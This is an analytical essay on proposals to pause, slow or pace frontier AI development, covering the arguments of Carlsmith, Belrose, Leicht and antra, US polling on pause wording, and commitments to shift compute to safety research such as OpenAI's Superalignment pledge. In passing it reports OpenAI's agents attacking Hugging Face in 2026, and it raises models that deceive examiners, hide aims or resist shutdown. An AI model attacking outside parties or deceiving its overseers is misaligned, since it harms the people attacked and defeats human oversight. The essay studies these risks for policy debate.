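How long a delay needs to be depends on who does the alignment research, though a six-month pause suits none of the options below. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, points out that human alignment researchers are few and slow, so a hard version of the problem could take them a very long time. AI systems might do the research much faster, but then the rules must allow capable models and plenty of computing power for inference. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to make people more intelligent and have them solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than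 a decade if it relies on biological brains. Copying a human brain into software might eventually be quicker, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

Some supporters of a ban conclude that the safety community should give up technical work and put all its effort into campaigning. Carlsmith disagrees, and I think his assumptions support him. He expects some banned training to continue under any real moratorium, and the moratorium to end within years, so somebody needs to have made progress on safety by then.

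### Does safety research need stronger models?

Researchers might want stronger models for two different reasons, as specimens to study or as workers to do the research.

Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, thought safety researchers needed interesting models to experiment on. She considered the safety research done before such models existed worse than useless, because it had created dead-end ideas that still confused the field. Her main example was *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Daniel Filan objected that Bostrom had got some things right and had even described something like the direction of current research. Alexander concluded that the book had some useful theory, but that most of its practical speculation was out of date. Belrose's argument counts against theorising with nothing to test, but a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4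 to experiment on, and one in late 2026 would leave them with much more.

The dispute resurfaced in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation between a supporter of a pause and an opponent, antra, who is a main contributor to Anima Labs. A reader replied that everything depends on whether safety methods that work on one model carry over to the next, stronger one. If they do, a pause gives researchers more time to find good methods on the models they have, but if they don't, superintelligence ends badly with or without a pause. The reader asked whether two to five years of research on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and nothing stronger would have produced techniques that prevented the Hugging Face attack. The reader didn't know, and had almost no hope for superintelligence if the answer was no.

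Alignment methods may survive a small step up in capability and fail on a large one. One reader expected alignment to weaken from each model to the next, as the body's defences against cancer weaken with age. If that is right, researchers will eventually need a stronger model, but it should be only slightly stronger, and they should get it only when they have finished working with the last one.

Without training anything new, laboratories could gather some evidence on whether safeguards carry over to later models. They have several generations of models, so they could develop a safeguard on an old one and check whether it still works on its successors. The results would only cover steps the industry has already taken, and the next step may be different.

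The case for stronger models as workers seems better to me, because human researchers are scarce. Carlsmith puts most of his hope in automated alignment research and thinks a moratorium should make room for it. That may not require new models if existing ones are good enough. If they aren't, developers face an awkward choice, because a model capable enough to help may also be the first one that nobody should trust with the job.

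### Slower, or stopped and restarted

People who prefer a slowdown to a pause usually argue that safety research may need more advanced models, that nobody would know when it was safe to end a pause, and that it is hard to pick the right moment to start one. A slowdown avoids choosing either date, since it can begin at once and continue for as long as AI keeps improving. One version would spread the progress made in 2025 over five to ten years, so that workers could retrain and legislators could catch up.

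Supporters of a pause reply that the same points apply to continuing. If a pause shows that research does need stronger models, governments can lift it and proceed slowly. Critics who ask how we would know it was safe to restart face the same question about continuing. Choosing the right speed is as hard as choosing the right date, and a stop is probably simpler to write into law because there is no agreed unit for an AI speed limit.

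I think the reply succeeds on the question of knowledge. People do learn something from further scaling, as they did from the Hugging Face attack, but they don't learn in advance that the next model is safe. The politics differ, though, because scaling can continue without anyone deciding anything, whereas a pause ends only when somebody takes responsibility for ending it. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, feared that nobody would. He cited supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering.

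How much this matters depends on how much harm waiting too long would do, which Carlsmith tries to estimate. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's delay has to cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worth it. The lower figure applies if one counts threats to civilisation, and the higher if one counts individual deaths. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for some years, but perhaps not for decades.

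When a moratorium should end therefore depends on how fast the risk is still falling, not on its starting level. If the risk is still 5% but research has stopped reducing it, further delay only adds the other dangers. Carlsmith therefore objects to demands for formal proof or near-total consensus before development resumes. His objection counts against the "broad scientific consensus" that the 2025 superintelligence statement requires. His figures are rough, and the conclusion would change if the world grew more dangerous during the delay for other reasons.

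Carlsmith also prefers a series of gates to one long pause in which researchers solve the problem before the race resumes. At each level of capability, developers would stop until they met the standard for the next one, and the standards could change as evidence came in or as illicit projects caught up. Development would be paused in many individual months, so over ten years this would look like a slowdown.

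Responsible scaling policies also make a pause conditional, and *RSPs are pauses done right* defends them for that reason. Because the pause applies only when a model has capabilities relevant to a specific harm, advocates can point to what it would prevent, so people take the proposal more seriously. Governments may also find it easier to act once most companies have committed, since they only have to make the reckless minority comply. However, the tests may miss a dangerous capability, and a company that sets its own conditions can change them.

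### Pausing at the best moment

The organisers of the 2023 debate couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter, although many participants had signed it. Alexander says the letter was a compromise that hardly anybody wanted for its own sake. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. After the pause, the world would be roughly where it had started, except that less scrupulous rivals would have caught up and more powerful chips would be available.

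A "surgical" pause is meant to work better because its start date and length are chosen deliberately. It should begin just before developers build a dangerous system, because that is when safety researchers have the most advanced models they can safely work with. It should last slightly less than the leading company's head start over its rivals. In Alexander's example, a company two years ahead would pause for just under two years. The leading company could do this alone, since it would only be using up its lead, though an agreement with other developers could allow a longer pause.

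Perhaps nobody will recognise when dangerous AI is imminent, or know exactly how far behind the rivals are. Supporters advise caution about both, which in practice means starting the pause earlier and keeping it shorter than would be ideal. The plan also depends on researchers gaining a lot from waiting for better models. If GPT-4 could have kept them busy for years, as Alexander's contacts suggested, there was much less reason to wait.

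*The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI by the time they decide to. One is more efficient training. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. A pause would presumably slow this progress too, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Still, each year spent waiting for the perfect moment makes the eventual pause harder to enforce.

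In his essay, Amodei in effect claims that the moment has come or nearly come, though his conclusion is milder than a surgical pause. But governments can prepare before they settle the date. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and the AI employees asked for it in July.

David Manheim proposed another solution to the timing problem, a pause that lasts until governments have set up a regulator for frontier models. Sanders and Casar's bill takes this approach. Alexander expects such a regulator to err towards caution, as housing authorities in San Francisco do, and to block a lot of harmless progress. Someone who fears extinction might accept that. But a regulator doesn't help if a model can deceive its examiners or is dangerous even during testing, and people who expect that tend to favour a total stop.

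### Asking for a stop outright

The argument for saying "stop" is that a clear demand is harder for opponents and legislators to dilute, and that many advocates already want a stop and mislead people when they ask for less.

Leahy and Gabe press the second premise hard. They had often heard people say that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be great but isn't feasible, so they would campaign for something feasible and keep quiet about the rest. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, and say it also harms those who do speak openly, because politicians then tell them that theirs is a minority view even among safety researchers. By their account, Amodei had used his company's scaling policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

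Readers objected that supporting a second-best policy is not a lie. A campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly ask for $15 because it might pass, as long as she doesn't deny wanting $20. Another reader doubted that most people at these organisations privately believed what Leahy and Gabe wanted them to say. Both objections seem right to me, but neither answers the milder charge that silence can mislead. One reader recalled Altman's appearance before the Senate in May 2023. He had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but when a senator brought this up, he talked about jobs. After another witness pointed out that he hadn't named his worst fear, he said only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

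How easily a demand can be diluted depends on its wording. "Pause" has proved so easy to dilute that the best-known call for one had no defenders six months later. "Stop" has fewer possible meanings, but an outright demand gives up the ambiguity that helped the employees agree on their July statement. Someone who thinks the danger is a decade away may reasonably want to build a broad coalition first.

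### Whether a pause would backfire

In *Press Play To Continue*, written shortly after Sanders presented his data-centre bill in March 2026, Anton Leicht argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He thinks AI development has gone unusually well so far because hardware limits its speed, several private companies compete at the frontier and democracies control most of the supply chain. In his view, a pause would put all of this at risk.

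Leicht also thinks a moratorium has the wrong supporters. They come from the populist left and the populist right, whose shared ideas rarely become law, and moderates can easily show that they aren't against technology by condemning it. If a pause did pass, he expects that politicians facing an election would enact the easy domestic part and leave the treaty for later. Computing power, money and talent would then move to other countries, beyond the reach of American voters. He therefore considers the pause that campaigners are likely to get worse than none. Leicht would start with transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, go on to independent audits, and then intervene narrowly where the audits find problems.

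Defenders of a pause have answered most of Leicht's points. They say a pause is meant to buy time to improve the situation, whereas he treats it as a random redraw of the circumstances. They argue that public concern about AI is growing quickly, so this year's Congress is a poor guide to what can pass. They also note that the data-centre bill already includes a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Leicht's fear, they say, comes true only if safety advocates are strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence what it contains, which they consider unlikely. Finally, they ask what he would do if an audit found that a model was too dangerous to continue, which his plan does not clearly address.

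I'm less sure that the combination is unlikely, because small groups often popularise an idea that larger ones then write into law. Leicht argued that a radical demand helps only when moderates have a gentler version to offer. He saw none, since Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the whole premise, calling it "idiocy" and "China First". But six months later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered a gentler version when they called for frontier development to be paced. This doesn't prove that the radicals helped, since the Hugging Face attack is a more obvious explanation for those calls.

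Belrose had made a broader case in 2023, listing ten harmful effects she expected if only some countries paused. Illegal laboratories would rent hardware abroad. The least cautious researchers would go to work for companies in other countries, perhaps remotely, and those countries' governments would invest heavily to get ahead. Legal laboratories would exploit gaps in the definition of a frontier model, safety researchers would have to wait for official approval, and enforcement would become harder every year as hardware got cheaper. Ending the pause would become a culture-war issue unconnected with the science. Countries inside and outside the agreement would quarrel over it, possibly violently, and progress elsewhere would set a deadline that made a gradual restart difficult.

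No country has paused, so these predictions remain untested. The one about loopholes looks more plausible now that so much improvement comes after pretraining. Her optimism about safety looks weaker. She took the good behaviour of language models in 2023 as a sign that alignment was going fairly well, and critics replied that a model may say nice things to the people who control it and still have other aims. The Hugging Face attack shows that a model's good behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to what thousands of agents will do with a difficult task, though it doesn't establish that the model has hidden aims.

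Most of Belrose's objections also apply to a slowdown. Strictly limiting the pace of development in a few countries would encourage researchers to leave, and would need a definition of "frontier" and somebody to enforce it. Her argument therefore applies to any effective restriction without wide international agreement. She didn't want such an agreement either, because she thought a successful one would require some degree of global tyranny. Manheim replied that treaties usually do some good even when they fall short, and that none has yet led to tyranny. Alexander thought it more likely that nobody would sign the treaty or that it wouldn't work. He also noted that governments can negotiate now and sign only if enough others do.

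Carlsmith takes the concern about power more seriously than Alexander does. A national regulator can stop a company's project without building any AI itself, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft they don't make. Rival states have no such neutral body above them, so a serious international scheme may end up placing development in one joint project or relying on one dominant country to police the others. Carlsmith still supports efforts to make restraint possible, but would not support every version of it.

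### Incentives while the pause lasts

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* contains the most detailed attack on the idea that researchers would do the necessary science during a pause. antra first argues that countries would benefit from cheating. A country gains little from a secret nuclear weapon, because the weapon deters only those who know about it, but a secret AI system is useful from the first day. Few people now look for ways to train strong models cheaply, because the big laboratories would build such models first with more chips. If a pause removed that advantage, talented people who now stay out would have a reason to try. antra doubts that governments could restrict training for more than three or four years before somebody defected.

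The people running the pause would have poor incentives too. Companies now learn from customers and failures, but during a pause they would need approval from committees, which antra expects lobbyists to capture. More funding for alignment would not be enough either, since antra has seen whole fields wither despite generous budgets. A last worry is that AI systems might come to treat people as adversaries if people held back their development out of mistrust.

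Readers pushed back on most of this. One objection was that nobody can hide a data centre that uses several gigawatts. antra answered that efficiency research needs only some megawatts, which can be concealed. One reader then asked why cheaper training should become more profitable, given that companies already want it. I'd answer that it becomes more attractive compared with the alternatives, though it is hard to say how many people would switch. The same reader preferred a committee that pursues the right goal badly to a market that pursues the wrong goal well. A pause on frontier training also leaves existing AI systems running, so it isn't obvious why they should resent it. They might have their own reasons to fear a more powerful and badly aligned successor.

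The exchange hardly addresses the more ordinary problem of researchers' incentives. If a company can resume training as soon as its researchers report that a model is safe, they are under pressure to report that it is. But they may delay that report if their jobs exist only because of the pause. Outside evaluators reduce the pressure to declare a model safe, provided that somebody other than the company pays them.

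The supporter of a pause came away more cautious, but still wanted to keep it as an option and to have the legislation drafted before the next disaster, so that nobody would have to write it in a panic. antra thought that even good legislation had only a 50% chance of working, on optimistic assumptions, and that bad legislation could do permanent damage.

### Would people worried about jobs support the same measure?

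Holly Elmore argued in 2023 that campaigners should take their case to the public, because people in most Western countries dislike AI and want to stop it. These people have different reasons and would want different rules. Someone losing work to an existing model gains little from a halt to training the next one, and would rather limit what employers may do with AI. People who live near a planned data centre don't want it built there. Those who fear a loss of control care most about what happens inside the laboratory before any product exists, which nobody else would notice.

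Leicht expects concern about catastrophic risk, the less popular cause, to lose whenever these interests conflict. Jobs and the environment have larger constituencies and better-funded lobbies, so the coalition might win restrictions on the use of AI but give up restrictions on its development inside companies. New York's data-centre moratorium fits this pattern because it does not restrict training runs in existing buildings.

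Workers whose jobs are safe from today's models have reason to want slower progress towards models that could replace them. A halt to frontier training would therefore serve both these workers and people who fear extinction, at least at first. The two groups would probably disagree about when to end it. Workers might be satisfied with income support and time to retrain, while safety researchers would want evidence about the models, and either group could reach its goal years before the other.

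Leicht observes that the same broad coalition held together against the ban on state regulation, when its members only had to block something. To pass a moratorium, they would also need to agree on definitions and exemptions. Some safety campaigners accept this risk. They would welcome any delay a data-centre moratorium caused, and they argue that a movement against AI is forming anyway, so they should try to influence it.

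### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

After the 2023 debate, Manheim said his biggest surprise was "how misleading the terms being used were". Many opponents of a pause were attacking something its supporters had not proposed. Elmore complained to Alexander that the distinction he drew between a mere pause and a regulatory one came from opponents, because most pause campaigners want a long pause that would cover both. The confusion continued into 2026, when one reader of the exchange with antra listed meanings of "the Pause" that ranged from a permanent ban to a halt in training with a little research allowed.

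If advocates of a pause and advocates of a slowdown both accept repeated stops with conditions for resuming, their disagreement is mostly about terminology, though they would still have to agree on how strict the conditions are. The dispute over whether it is "lying" to ask for less than one wants is also mostly about the word, since both sides accept that silence can mislead.

Other disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could narrow them. They include whether a safeguard developed on one model works on the next, which laboratories could start testing now, and how much computing power a secret project could hide. People also disagree about whether researchers and money would leave a country that paused, whether its government would restart training when the evidence allowed, and whether demanding a complete stop makes milder measures easier to pass or discredits them. The best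 current evidence on whether governments would restart comes from moratoria in other fields.

Manheim credited Belrose with convincing him that the great majority of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. That may have been true of the people in that debate. antra, however, sees value in futures where humans have lost power but life and many kinds of minds flourish. Others in the same conversation found such futures unacceptable. How long a pause should last also depends on values. Bostrom, in an analysis that Carlsmith discusses, considers only people alive today and concludes that a delay of more than a few years is rarely in their interest, because many of them would die waiting for the medical benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith also counts future generations and would accept a delay of at least a few years, and potentially quite a bit longer.

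## Surveys and experiments on wording

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and a clear majority supports a temporary pause when asked about it by itself. When pollsters offer strict safety rules as the alternative, most people prefer the rules. These polls don't show which name for a measure works best, because pollsters have rarely changed the name while keeping everything else the same.

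### Polls taken after the summer's incidents

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between September 16 and 18, 2026, days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. Very few wanted AI stopped completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and the most common view was that development should slow down. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Someone can hold both views if she thinks the country has a lead to spare or expects China to slow down as well. But a legislator can't infer from these answers what to do if China refuses to slow down.

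In an early October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The table compares the poll's result on the speed of AI development with those in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a summary of an American survey of attitudes to AI.

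| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS survey, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The share who answered "too fast" hardly differs between February and October, although OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in between. The Economist and YouGov had already found 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Different pollsters' results often vary by this much, so the incidents could have shifted opinion by several points without a clear change in these figures.

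Few people may also have heard of the attack. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups with liberals and conservatives in late July and in August, in which participants used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which fairly convinced liberals but not conservatives. In August the firm used the story of the Hugging Face attack instead. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), most participants hadn't heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks stopped sounding like scaremongering. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, but they preferred specific measures, such as compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", to "more regulation". The firm had also rewritten other parts of the script, so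 the story may not explain all of the change.

### A pause by itself, and a pause against safety rules

Between July 30 and August 4, 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". Of these, 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. Verasight reported these figures in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, but that title is broader than the question. A respondent could favour this pause and still have been happy for OpenAI to release GPT-5, as it did in August.

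Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. On superhuman AI, 64% thought that companies should never develop it (30%) or should do so only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. Respondents first read long descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI and rated lists of benefits and risks, so the poll measures what people think after a short lesson paid for by an institute that wanted a pause. The institute published the results in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) on October 19, the same month as its statement on superintelligence.

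The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, offered people alternatives. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026, before the summer's incidents, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its questionnaire and results, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), include three choices between approaches to regulation:

- A ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.
- Regulatory guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
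- Guardrails beat the ban by 66% to 21%.

In the first of these questions, the second option was labelled "Ban" but described a moratorium. Building systems more powerful than today's would be "illegal for the time being", until research had proved them safe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls this option an "outright ban" in one place and "explicitly temporary" in another. Some respondents may have reacted to the label and others to the description, and the results don't show how many did each.

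Support for a ban, worded almost identically, fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no rules to guardrails. The institute concludes that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were calling for a ban. That is a sensible reading, but the guardrails option was also very attractive, because it would require companies to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons and from evading human control. If nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, respondents were comparing a ban with an option that no legislature can deliver.

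In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. This is also a conditional prohibition, but it is narrower and had almost four times the support of the "ban". The question also offered no competing option and did not use the word "ban", so the survey does not show how much each difference affected support.

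The institute found a similar but smaller effect for data centres. Support for forbidding construction of a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was building it with no rules on AI, and 38% when the alternative was building it with guardrails.

### Some people agree with everything

Respondents in the 2023 AIMS survey supported almost every restriction. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 69% supported a six-month pause, 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train it. When asked about government regulation that slows AI development, 71% said they supported it, but 37% said they opposed it when the question was about opposition. Those figures add up to 108%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 8% of the sample agreed with two contradictory statements.

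Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with any statement acquiescence. They can reduce it by mixing positive and negative statements. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) does this in its scale of support for slowing down AI development. Respondents rate three statements from 1 to 7, two in favour and one against: "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development". The paper reverses the score for the opposing statement before averaging all three.

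Its scale for banning advanced AI has three statements in favour and none against, while its scale for slowing down has two in favour and one against, which is reverse-scored. Someone who strongly agrees with every statement therefore scores 7 for a ban but only (7 + 7 + 1) / 3 = 5 for slowing down. She appears to prefer the ban, although she expressed no preference between the two. A fair comparison would need scales with the same balance of statements for and against.

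The Future of Life Institute's poll also suggests that some respondents agree with proposals without much commitment to them. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development. Since both approaches had majority support, at least a few respondents must have supported both.

Many respondents also know little about AI systems. Fewer than half of the adults in that poll could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could judge its ability to resist being shut down. An "immediate pause until safety is proven" was the second most popular option among those who scored worst on knowledge of AI, while those who scored best preferred rules like the ones for medicines. It is unclear whether either group knew what a training run is, or that a pause on pretraining would leave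 ChatGPT working as before.

### Why separate polls can't measure the effect of a word

On April 14, 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about pausing certain kinds of AI research. It estimated that 51% of the population would support a pause, 25% would oppose one and 20% were neutral. In YouGov's polls, which Rethink Priorities was partly trying to replicate, support ranged from 58% to 61% across several framings. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure.

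Wording might explain why the polls found different levels of support, but the polls also differed in their dates, their samples and perhaps the answers they offered. A randomised experiment removes these other explanations. Researchers randomly assign the people in one sample to different wordings and compare support between the groups. The groups are alike on average in everything else, including politics, age and knowledge, so the difference in support estimates the effect of the wording.

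Detecting a small effect still requires a large sample. If two groups of size *n* give support levels *p₁* and *p₂*, the standard error of the difference is √[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n*]. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about ±4.4 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points would require about 4,400 people in each group. Most of the polls above had between 1,000 and 2,100 people in total.

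The AIMS survey tried two framings of a six-month pause. In 2023, 69.1% supported the pause when the question gave the supporters' framing and 65.9% when it gave the critics' (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). The 3.2-point difference could be due to chance in a survey of that size, and it measures the effect of framing only if respondents got one version or the other at random. If the effect is real, the critics' framing reduces support only slightly.

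The AI Policy Institute's first well-known poll, which YouGov conducted with 1,001 Americans in 2023, had a short version and a more detailed one. In the short version, 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up, as Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported. In the detailed version, 72% still preferred slowing it down, but 15% preferred speeding it up. The extra detail may have persuaded undecided people to favor speeding up without reducing support for slowing down.

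There is better experimental evidence that framing can change support for AI rules in general. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. A positive message about AI's effects on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. However, the message gave people a reason to like AI, whereas changing "pause" to "pacing" gives them no new information, so the effect of a name alone may well be smaller.

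### Does competition with China reduce support?

Pollsters have mentioned China in several ways, but mostly without a comparison group that wasn't told about it. In December 2025, 8 in 10 of the 1,001 registered voters in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option didn't mention that the country might lose its lead by being cautious, which is what opponents of a slowdown fear.

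The AI Policy Institute put the objection more forcefully in its June 2026 survey, which asked about working with other countries on safety standards and included the opponents' argument that China would continue without restrictions. Support was still 55%, with 26% opposed. In the same survey, 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release, but that was a different policy presented with different arguments, so the 16-point gap does not measure the effect of mentioning China.

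Voters care about foreign rivals. In the June survey, 71% ranked keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage above developers' freedom to innovate. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half considered competing with China highly important, well below the share who said the same of human control. Republicans gave competition with China more weight than Democrats did. Some conservative men told Engagious they feared that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

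These results suggest that the China argument persuades a minority, mainly on the right, but that most people still want caution after hearing it. None of the results shows how much the argument changes support for a pause.

### An experiment on pause and redirection

No known experiment directly compares a pause with a redirection into safety research, or tests "pacing" against the older words. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a design that researchers could adapt. Respondents choose between two proposals for regulating AI, each with a randomly assigned purpose (strengthening people's safety or technological innovation), author (officials or companies), and scope (national or international). Because the stated purpose varies independently of most other features, the design can isolate its effect on support for regulation in general.

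For a moratorium, the researchers would have to test the name and the measure separately. In the first part, every respondent would read about the same rule: for 12 months, no company may start a training run above a certain size, and companies must give part of the computing power this frees to safety research. The researchers would randomly assign each respondent a version that calls the rule a pause, a slowdown, pacing or a redirection into safety research, or gives it no name, so any difference in support would come from the name. None of the names would be grossly misleading, since the rule includes both a halt and more safety research.

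In the second part, the measure would have no name and its content would vary. One group would read about the halt alone, another about the safety research alone, and a third about both. This would show whether people object to stopping or only to the word "pause". Half of each group in both parts would also read that China might not follow.

Detecting a 5-point difference in support between any two names would take about 1,600 people for each name, or 8,000 in the first part. Finding out whether the China argument reduces support for one name by 5 points more than another would take about four times as many. Respondents should also answer a question or two to check that they understood the rule, and have a chance to do something that takes effort, such as writing to their representative. Asking them again a month later would show whether the effect of the name lasts after they have been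 exposed to ordinary news and argument.

### Researchers and officials

Evidence about AI researchers is older and less direct. *Why They're Worried* (2023) examined why experts signed the Future of Life Institute's "pause" letter, and grouped their reasons as a need to slow down, a way out for developers, a prompt to regulators and a call for public attention. Someone who doubts that a six-month pause would happen or do much good could still sign for any of the last three reasons. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how the signer would answer a survey question on the pause itself.

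*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared machine-learning researchers' priorities with the public's. On average, researchers rated the importance of reducing the risks of US-China competition over AI at 1.77 out of 3, while the public rated it at 2.52. The wording may again explain part of the gap. The question was about technology companies and governments managing the problem carefully, and some researchers may have thought the risk was real but doubted that those bodies could help. The survey also predates ChatGPT.

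The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, ranging from former under secretaries to retired generals and admirals. The Future of Life Institute supported this survey as well. Mauro (2026) discusses the results in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. An expert who finds the risk too high could want a pause, but could equally want better safeguards or a faster military programme to control the technology first.

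### Support for a measure and votes for a candidate

Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by an advocacy group, cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". The question includes an argument for regulation and doesn't require voters to give up anything else they want from a candidate.

In a January survey of 8,559 Americans by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, though its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year. The survey took place months before the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reported in October that data centres had since become prominent in major midterm races, but voters who oppose a data centre planned near their home may not have formed a view on training runs.

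## Moving effort from capabilities to safety research

Nobody outside a company can tell whether it has broken a promise to "invest more in safety". A rule that redirects effort to safety research therefore has to specify which resource moves, what work it goes to, what total the share is measured against, and who checks compliance.

The resource moved to safety research can be staff, money or computing power. People are easy to count, but a safety researcher without chips can't do much with a large model. A budget mixes salaries with hardware, and accountants have a lot of freedom in dividing shared costs. Computing power is probably the best measure, because an auditor with access to a cluster's records can add up the chip-hours. But the auditor can't reliably tell from those records what a job was for.

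In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) listed the work they had in mind, including overseeing models that can produce false but convincing answers, making models behave predictably in new situations, and interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings). They also included tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a model is inclined to use them, and defences against AI-enabled attacks. Companies may want to add their own security to this list. They would pay for some of that security anyway to protect their trade secrets, so a quota that counts it may change little.

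### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to this, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarizes a later New Yorker investigation as putting the team's share at 1–2%.

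OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. In the original announcement, OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, but it gave the purpose as aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it was due 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the literal terms of the commitment.

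The words "secured to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. If the promise meant a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company's total then grew fivefold each year, those chips would be 4% of the total after one year and 0.8% after two.

Counting staff would have given a different picture of the same events. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August. OpenAI had meanwhile moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw a case for this but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers may do better work alongside the people who build the models, but outsiders can no longer count them once the groups are merged.

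### A third of the budget

Bengio and his co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. VentureBeat reported on the first version of their paper in October 2023, a week before the British AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The final version appeared in *Science* on May 20, 2024.

Bengio and colleagues described a third of a company's budget as comparable to what it spends on capabilities, but a company that put the rest into capabilities would be spending twice as much on them. The proposal has no deadline or auditor. It also covers "inclusive AI development", such as reducing bias, so a company could meet much of the target with worthwhile projects unrelated to loss of control.

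At least one leading developer appears to be far below a third. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels, that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. Safety's share of all the company's computing power must be smaller, because Anthropic also serves customers. The comparison with a third is only rough, because computing power is only part of a research budget.

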